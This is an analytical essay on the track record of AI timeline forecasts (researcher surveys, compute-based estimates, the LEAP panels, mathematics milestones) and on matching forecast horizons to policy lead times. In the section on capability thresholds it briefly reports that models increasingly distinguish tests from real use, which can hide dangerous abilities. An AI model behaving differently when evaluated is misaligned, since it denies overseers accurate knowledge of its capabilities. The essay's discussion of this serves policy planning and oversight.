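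Expecting fast progress did not by itself make people more accurate. Among AI Digest respondents, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but its results include only people who agreed to share their names, and staff who did badly had less reason to agree.

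Choosing the most prominent predictions makes forecasters look far too optimistic. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger grades what it considers the loudest public claims, and only one of the first five to be settled came true. It predicted a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the tournament's participants had thought very unlikely. One of the failures was Elon Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk made a similar prediction in August 2026, this time for the end of 2027.

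Scenarios need a different standard from median forecasts. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its creators thought most likely, but most of them expected the main milestones later than the scenario shows. Eli Lifland, for instance, had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't mean his own forecasts were too aggressive.

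Reviews written before a forecast's deadline, including Todd's, are biased toward finding underestimates. If a forecast says AI will reach 14% on a benchmark by the end of 2026, a model that scores 33% proves it too low immediately, but nobody can call a forecast of 90% too high until the year ends. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 could still turn out to be too high, but in October it was too early to count it as an error. The 2022 tournament's Olympiad question has the same bias, because a question about when something will happen resolves early only if it happens early.

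## Forecasts decades ahead and milestones with dates

Hardly any AI forecasts made decades ahead have come due. One exception dates from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level AI would take 50 years or more. They were right, since nobody had built it by 2022. They also did better than the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But "at least 50 years" is a weak forecast, because it is equally correct whether human-level AI takes 55 years or 500.

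Later polls asked for dates. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It is too early to score these forecasts, but researchers can repeat the question to see whether the dates stay stable, and check how accurate similar forecasters were about milestones that came sooner.

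### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed authors of papers at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000, and 15% took part, according to its *FAQ*.

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do certain tasks, such as folding laundry or proving a new theorem. The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks and the 2023 survey covered 39. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task, and when they would be able to do every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

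| Round | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. Because the two dates are 13 years apart, at least one of them is wrong by six and a half years or more. AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

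A separate team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed researchers in late 2019. Their *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among respondents who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

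Forecasts for particular tasks were steadier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for 32 tasks that were in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Part of the contrast comes from how far away the dates were, since cutting the remaining wait by a third moves a date 37 years away by about 12 years and a date six years away by only two.

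### How wording changes the dates

In 2023, respondents predicted that every occupation would be automated 69 years later than every task. This is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the answers is off by 34 years or more. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. People may think of occupations as including more physical work, or may have predicted when companies would adopt the technology instead of when it would be feasible. The two questions also followed different lead-ins. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated.

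A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. AI Impacts gave the two versions equal weight because it did not know which was more accurate. The 17-year difference is larger than the much-discussed 13-year shift in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

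The published dates also depend on the analysis. Each person gives three points, and the analyst fits a curve to them and combines everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

Surveying more people does not solve these problems. The 2023 estimate has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to greater agreement. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of average opinion, but not necessarily of the date. People who took their first degree in Asia, for instance, expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

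### Was the 2016 survey "just right"?

The forecasts with nearer dates can be checked. Scott Alexander scored the 2016 survey in Asterisk in 2023, using the median date for each of the 32 milestones. By his count, six had come earlier than expected and six later, and the errors were small. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence range. They had expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

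The tally of six early and six late depends on how strictly one counts. In Alexander's table, 11 milestones had been reached. Six came four or five years early, two came in the expected year, and three came half a year or a year late. Another five, including laundry folding and telephone banking, were overdue. Counting every delay, however small, and the overdue milestones as late gives six early and eight late.

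Whether the researchers look too optimistic also depends on who decides that AI has reached a milestone. Alexander's table for 2016 marks two milestones as reached, transcribing accented speech as well as a person can and building a 3D model from a video, but his table for the 2022 survey marks both as not reached. If the second table is correct, only four milestones came earlier than forecast and eight came later, which would make the researchers look too optimistic.

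The same kind of researchers did much worse in 2022, when AI Impacts repeated the survey. Nine of the milestones had been reached by the time Alexander wrote, all before the median predicted date. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three had been reached before the survey began. For example, an AI system had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

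Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. He cites Platt's law, a joke that transformative AI is always about 30 years away. If respondents had always given the same number of years, their dates would have moved back by six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and if they had always named the same date, the dates would not have moved. The median milestone's date moved back by three years, halfway between the two. On this account, the 2016 respondents did well because "about seven years" happened to be right for several language tasks that year. The same answer was wrong in 2022, when AI was months away from doing them.

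The 2023 scoring of the survey also left out the milestones with the most distant dates, because nobody could yet say whether those dates were wrong. One was proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, which the 2016 respondents expected in 2066. AI had done this by autumn 2026 at the latest, 40 years early. For the 11 milestones that Alexander counted as reached, the average date error was 2.6 years. Including the theorem milestone raises the average to 5.7 years but leaves the median at four. Whether the 2016 survey was "just right" therefore depends on whether one judges it by its typical error or its largest.

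### Mathematics from three years away to six months away

Mathematics offers a rare chance to compare forecasts of nearly the same achievement made as it came closer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute subject expertise. OpenAI released solutions to more than 100 other open problems on 6 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

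In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected long-standing problems such as these to be solved in 27 years, later than any of the other 38 tasks. Todd reports that the December 2024 round gave a date of about 2054. The LEAP experts gave their 10% chance by 2027 in a survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

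A rough conversion makes these comparable. If an event is equally likely in every year and has even odds of happening within 27 years, its chance is about 2.5% a year. Applying the same assumption to each forecast gives the chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2026:

| Forecasters and date | What AI had to do | Forecast | Chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | Even odds by 2050 | About 8% |
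| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Even odds by about 2054 | About 5% |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027 | About 6% |
| Human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | Solve a Millennium problem | 5% in 2026 | 5% |

The probability stayed between 5% and 8% while the forecast horizon shrank from about three years to six months. With less time left, a constant probability means that forecasters thought success in any given month had become more likely. But the last group also knew that AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and that its best FrontierMath score had passed 40%, and they still gave the outcome no better odds than researchers had in 2023. Their Brier score on the question is 0.90, close to the worst possible.

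The wording of the questions can't explain why the forecasts failed. LEAP's question was the easiest to satisfy, because it would count a proof by a mathematician who had substantial help from AI. The researcher surveys also set a low bar, since a lab only had to be capable of solving such a problem within a year. By that definition, the milestone may already have been reached in September 2025, while LEAP's experts were answering. The question from summer 2026 was stricter, but the Navier–Stokes solution fits it well. Only a question about winning a prize would still be open. Daily Baltic reports that the prizes for the AI-assisted solutions remain unclaimed and that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek one. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) describes troubling questions about how OpenAI obtained the result, but these concern the company's conduct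 and would not change the answer to any of the four forecasting questions.

One missed forecast is weak evidence of poor calibration. But Alexander writes that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he spoke to don't think AI is a special case. AI forecasting systems, which now match the best people on ordinary questions, made the same error. Many other problems were also solved within weeks, so the Navier–Stokes result wasn't an isolated stroke of luck.

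Todd, who gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, says he did not expect FrontierMath scores to approach their maximum so quickly. He also thought there might be a large gap between FrontierMath's hard problems, which have known answers, and problems that need a new idea. Many mathematicians were surprised as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the October results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

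The broad measures were much less surprising. In October 2025, Ho and colleagues extended a straight-line trend, and a year later the best mathematics score was ahead of it by less than five months of progress. The milestone, however, came decades before the date the researchers had given. The main error was misjudging how much ability a Millennium problem requires. No benchmark could have shown how much was needed, because no AI system had solved such a problem before September 2026.

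### Dates based on computing power

Some well-known forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does instead of judging tasks one by one. They predicted when computers would match the brain's computing power, and expected human-level AI around that time or somewhat later. This method requires forecasting both the hardware and what the hardware will allow.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Both came early. Japan's Earth Simulator exceeded it in 2002, and by 2017 a $699 graphics card could do 11 trillion operations a second. Human-level AI did not follow either milestone, though Moravec had allowed about 50 years, until 2038, for intelligent robots to become common.

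Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar calculation in 1999. He put the brain at around 10^16 operations a second and predicted human-level AI in 2029 (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). His hardware forecast was too optimistic. He expected a $1,000 device to match the brain by about 2019, but a $699 graphics card released in 2020 did roughly 30 trillion ordinary operations a second, a few hundred times fewer than his figure for the brain. His 2029 date could still prove correct despite the error in one of the steps behind it.

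The two brain estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years, this difference alone moves the date by 20 years, even with a perfect forecast of hardware.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. These dates look much more plausible now than they did to most researchers at the time. But Legg has said that Kurzweil's book helped form his view, so his dates are not independent support for Kurzweil's.

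Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the most detailed forecast of this kind. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her estimates ranged from the computation a human brain does by adulthood, about 10^24 operations, to all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. She then projected the price of computing, spending on training and improvements in algorithms to estimate when developers could afford each amount. Her median date was about 2050.

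The range spans 17 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fourfold a year, crossing it takes about 28 years, so the choice of anchor matters more than any plausible error in the price of chips. Cotra moved her median to 2040 two years later. Her reasons mostly concerned capability, not hardware. She had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research would be enough, and that training it might be less demanding than she had assumed.

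These forecasters identified computing power as the main input decades before most people did, and expected it to grow exponentially for a long time. That was a successful long-range forecast of an aggregate trend, even if the exact figures were off. Their forecasts of AI capability are still unresolved.

Survivorship bias makes this record look better than it is. People remember the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg partly because their dates now seem reasonable, while they remember Simon's mostly as a warning. If 50 forecasters had chosen dates spread evenly over a century, about five would be within five years of the right answer by luck. Some forecasters who extrapolated past progress underestimated how fast AI would advance. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in the previous 20 years towards human-level ability. At the rate they reported,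 human-level AI was a century or more away.

### AGI dates and short-run accuracy

The latest expert dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the LEAP survey of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster date was 2047.

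These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. LEAP also defines AGI's arrival by opinion, as the point when more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists.

The panel's view of AI's distant effects has changed little, even though its near-term forecasts were often badly wrong. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The long-run forecast may have been stable because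 it was sound, or because panellists didn't apply what they had learned from their recent errors. Nobody can tell which until much nearer 2040.

The 2022 tournament was partly a test of whether short-range accuracy could be used to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that it could not. The organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, and the more accurate groups had no consistently different view of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

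This falls short of showing that short-run skill is irrelevant. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the groups of participants were nearly equal in accuracy, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The test also concerned beliefs about catastrophe, not dates for AGI, and someone may expect AGI soon but still think the risk is small. A better test is due in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

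### When to use trends and when to use first principles

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in March 2025 that the right forecasting method depends on the task. For tasks that AI already does fairly competently, he thinks past trends are usually the more reliable guide to how fast it will progress. For tasks that it can't do at all, or does very badly, he recommends reasoning from first principles about how difficult the task is and what resources it needs. He also thinks most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks of the second kind, so forecasters looking more than a few years ahead should not rely on AI's present abilities, or even on how fast those abilities are improving.

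The way researchers build capability indexes challenges the idea that long-run trends are easier to forecast. They can include a task only if some AI system can do part of it, so an index can rise exactly as predicted while the most important changes happen in tasks it doesn't cover.

Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts based on the assumption that future AI would resemble the AI of the time. In 2013, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in explicit rules, shortly before machine learning removed that limit. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025.

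Erdil considers a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu the latest example. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of work, measured by wages, and that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. With savings of about 15% on those tasks, AI would raise economic output by roughly 0.7% over ten years. Erdil finds this reasonable for slightly better language models but objects that it fixes the list of tasks at the start of a decade in which the list will probably grow. The ten years have not passed, so Acemoglu may still be right about output, which depends on adoption as well as ability.

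Forecasts from first principles are much less precise. Erdil begins with the human brain, which shows that about 10^15 operations a second are enough for any mental task a person can do. Over the billion seconds from birth to about age 30, that adds up to 10^24 operations of training. Developers have already passed both figures and usually have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The rest of the calculation has three steps.

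1. Finding that algorithm could take anywhere from the computation developers have already used, at most about 10^30 operations, to 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. Erdil treats each of the 15 factors of ten between them as equally likely to be enough.
2. He expects the total used to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 factors, a 20% chance.
3. He halves this in case the model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

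He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. The result also depends heavily on the upper limit. With Cotra's 10^41 in place of 10^45, the chance in the second step would be 27%. A planner can learn from such a wide range that something might happen by 2030, but the forecast could hardly be proved wrong, whether or not it happens.

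It may be more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks. Erdil expects AI to do well first where it has more data than people do and where human brains aren't especially efficient. Evolution had a very long time to improve movement and perception, but not scientific reasoning, so he predicted that science would be more exposed to automation than most people assumed. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the opposite order for some tasks. They thought AI would be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a Millennium problem.

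## Which horizons should guide policy

A forecast is useful for policy if it could change a decision and arrives early enough to act on. How early depends on the policy measure's lead time, which is the time between deciding on it and having it ready. The easiest horizon to forecast is not always the most important. Someone building a power station has no use for an accurate forecast of next month's benchmark scores, but a rough forecast for 2035 may change the station's design.

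Many AI forecasts fail the first test. Sempere observes that AI forecasting questions are rarely tied to a specific decision, citing a Metaculus question about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030.

### A worked example

Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach a dangerous capability in four years. Their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A government needs three years to prepare, and each year of being late is four times as bad as each year of being early.

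To find the best date to be ready, consider postponing it by one day.

1. If the capability has not arrived by then, the extra day saves one day of being early.
2. If it has arrived, the extra day adds one day of being late, which costs four times as much.
3. At the best date the two effects balance. If p is the chance that the capability has already arrived, 4p = 1 − p, so p is 20%.

The 20% point of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations below the average, so the government should be ready in 4 − 0.84 × 1.5, or about 2.7 years. Because preparation takes three years, it should start now, and it will still finish about three months after the best date. If the standard deviation were 0.5 years, the government should be ready in about 3.6 years and could wait about seven months before starting.

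A less predictable date therefore calls for earlier action, but only because being late costs more than being early:

| Cost of a year late, relative to a year early | Acceptable chance of being late | When to start (standard deviation 0.5 years) | When to start (standard deviation 1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | In 12 months | In 12 months |
| 4 times | 20% | In 7 months | At once, 3 months overdue |
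| 9 times | 10% | In 4 months | At once, 11 months overdue |

Put more simply, the government should start now if the chance that the capability arrives within the lead time exceeds the acceptable chance of being late. In the example, the chance that it arrives within three years is 25% with the larger standard deviation and 2% with the smaller one. The forecast doesn't have to be precise, since a government that believes 25% and one that believes 70% should both start now.

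The rule also works at longer horizons, where date errors are larger. In the earlier random-walk example, the date error at ten years is about two years if the drift is steady and about four if it changes over time. With the same costs, work on a measure that takes seven years to prepare could wait about 15 months in the first case but should have started four months ago in the second.

Bias in a forecast can matter more than uncertainty. If forecasters expect the capability in four years but should expect it in three, the best date to be ready is 1.7 years from now, and a government that starts today will miss it by more than a year. The calculation also assumes that costs rise steadily with delay, whereas a disaster could happen in the first month. But preparation usually has stages, so a government can begin with planning and hiring, which cost little, and reconsider before it spends heavily.

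### Lead times of different measures

The lead times below are approximate, and each measure needs a different kind of forecast.

| Measure | Useful forecast horizon | Most useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Days to months | Specific attacks or failures that current models make possible |
| Pre-release testing | Weeks to two years | Specific abilities of the next models |
| Legislation | One to several years | The range of possible speeds of overall progress |
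| Power supply and chip factories | Three to ten years | Total demand for computing |
| Education | Three to 15 years or more | Broad changes in the work people do |

An incident-response team has to act within hours or days, so it relies more on detection than on forecasts. Forecasts matter when a government decides how large the team should be and which skills it needs, because recruiting and training people takes months.

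The horizon for testing depends on how often tests take place. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers' safety practices every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If METR task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about a fifth during a 30-day review and triples between six-monthly assessments. To judge whether safeguards will remain adequate until the next assessment, an assessor needs a six-month forecast of specific abilities. Many recent forecasts over similar periods were too low.

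Legislation takes longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, which is fast for Congress, but introducing a bill is only the first step. A law must also remain useful as AI changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over four years, that compounds to a factor of between 16 and about 1,300. A law that covers only models above a fixed amount of training compute could soon miss models as capable as those it was written for, so legislators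 may do better to let an agency update the threshold.

Power supply depends on an aggregate trend that forecasters can estimate without knowing what the models will be able to do. At current growth rates, Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts. They think current construction in the US can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, enough for the lower part of the range but not the top. They report that a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, so a company that waits until 2028 for a better forecast probably won't have a new factory by 2030.

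Education has the longest lead time. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will turn 18 in 2040. The LEAP experts' dates for AGI range too widely for a school to know whether its pupils will start work before or after it. Schools can concentrate on skills that would be useful either way, and leave narrower job training to short adult courses that can change every year.

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each type of policy to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Support for research and talent should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is costly. Help for workers can depend on visible changes in jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the benefit and retraining systems that would provide it.

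### Planning by trend or by threshold

The case for planning around long-run trends is strongest for inputs to AI. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, scaling laws as moderately robust, and predictions of specific years as weak. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict dates. A shared trend can also help companies coordinate. The US chip industry built its plans around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Companies kept pace with the trend partly because they feared falling behind it.

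Planning based on trends therefore suits power stations and chip factories, although a break in the trend could leave them too large or too small. It works less well for specific dangers, because individual advances can come as a surprise even when the overall trend is easy to forecast. The ECI was close to its forecast in autumn 2026, but the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem surprised nearly everyone.

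Measured thresholds seem to avoid this problem because nobody has to predict a date. A developer tests each new model and adds safeguards once one reaches a set level of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improved.

But a slow measure has to start long before AI reaches the dangerous level, and deciding how long before requires a forecast. Suppose the danger comes from AI that can do a month's work, or 167 hours. The table shows the METR task length at which preparation would have to start:

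| Lead time of the measure | If task length doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 124 hours |
| 3 years | 10 minutes | 4.7 hours |

Thresholds reduce the need for forecasts only when the response is quick. The two starting levels are fairly close for a three-month measure, so an error in the growth rate does little harm, but they differ by a factor of almost 30 for a three-year measure.

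Policymakers also need reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Even a reliable result may not show how much harm a model can do, because attackers still face practical obstacles.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using AI milestones to prompt a review of existing plans, and advise against thresholds that automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single result changed policy dramatically. One of their examples of a milestone is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. The best models reached tasks of about one working week in November 2026, so two-week tasks are less than four months away if the current growth rate continues.

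### Preparing first for short timelines

Some people would prepare first for very fast AI progress. If progress is slow, governments can do more later with better information, but if it is fast, only early work will be ready in time. Much of that work would be useful either way. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of technical staff, independent testing and systems for monitoring AI progress.

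They also say that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, restrict defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. The argument for acting early can also justify almost any precaution, since a supporter can always claim that it might prevent a catastrophe.

Lead times weaken the argument further. A measure that takes three years to put in place won't be ready if the danger arrives in two, so preparing for short timelines means favouring quick measures, even when slower ones would do more good. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of an AI company's human researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought this would probably happen in 2027. A government that agreed with them would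 improve security and testing first, because it would expect school reform to take too long to help much.

When AGI's main effects will come also matters, not just when AGI will arrive. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Two governments could therefore agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 but disagree by decades about when its main effects will come. For many policy measures, the forecast of those effects matters more than the forecast of AGI's arrival, and it has even less of a track record.

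### Doubts about probability forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think probability forecasts of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, forecasters have no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the numbers make personal judgement look more precise than it is.

Forecasts of AGI dates have a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which expert forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Choosing forecasters by their track records may not help either. Sempere gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance each year, which happens about once in 50 years. Until it does, people who put the chance near zero will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%.

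However, a government that rejects probabilities still has to decide when to start. In the worked example, waiting is right only if the capability has a less than 20% chance of arriving within three years, so a government that waits is acting as if it believed this. Stating the number would at least let other people challenge it.

This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more convincing for near-term capabilities than for human extinction. Forecasters can use test results and growth rates to judge whether a capability has more than a 20% chance of arriving within three years. Reasonable people's estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 may differ by a factor of 100 or more, and the right decision may depend on who is correct.

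### Official scenarios for 2030

Governments have mostly responded to this uncertainty with scenarios. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe four:

- **Progress stalls.** AI can do many tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of supervision.
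- **Progress slows.** AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. The experts consulted for the report mostly expected something between the second and third scenarios but had little confidence in their predictions. The report gives no probabilities and advises governments to consider the full range.

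*International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers slower, continued and faster progress up to 2030. It draws on the OECD's work, so its agreement with the OECD is not independent evidence that the range is right. Bengio and colleagues use the range to explain what they call the evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society unprotected.

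A horizon of about four years suits measures that take two or three years to prepare. It is too long for testing the next model and too short for planning a child's education. A description of 2030 can also hide differences in timing. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, or reach the same level gradually in 2030. A measure ready in 2029 would be two years late in the first case and early in the second.

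The scenarios are also going out of date quickly. They use evidence up to October 2025, and by November 2026 AI could already complete tasks of about a working week, roughly the task length that the "progress slows" scenario describes for 2030. That scenario also covers how much guidance AI needs, so it could still prove right in other respects.

Supporters of scenarios can point to military planning. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Scenarios help identify measures that are useful in all of them, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. They help less with an expensive measure that would be valuable in one scenario and wasted in another, because someone then has to judge how likely each scenario is. Sempere adds that scenario planning may assume even more about the future than forecasting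 does, and may give no warning when every scenario is wrong.

### The forecasts behind Amodei's waiting period

A single measure can depend on several forecasts, as a proposal from November 2026 shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests five principles for US legislation, one of which would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will adopt a wait of only 14 days for now. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

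The rule doesn't depend on a date for AGI, because it applies whenever a company develops a much more capable model. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as "much more capable". A general capability index could mislead them, since a model might improve only slightly overall but a great deal at AI research.

Choosing the length of the wait does require forecasts. The first is how much the wait would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the median delay to several milestones:

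| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

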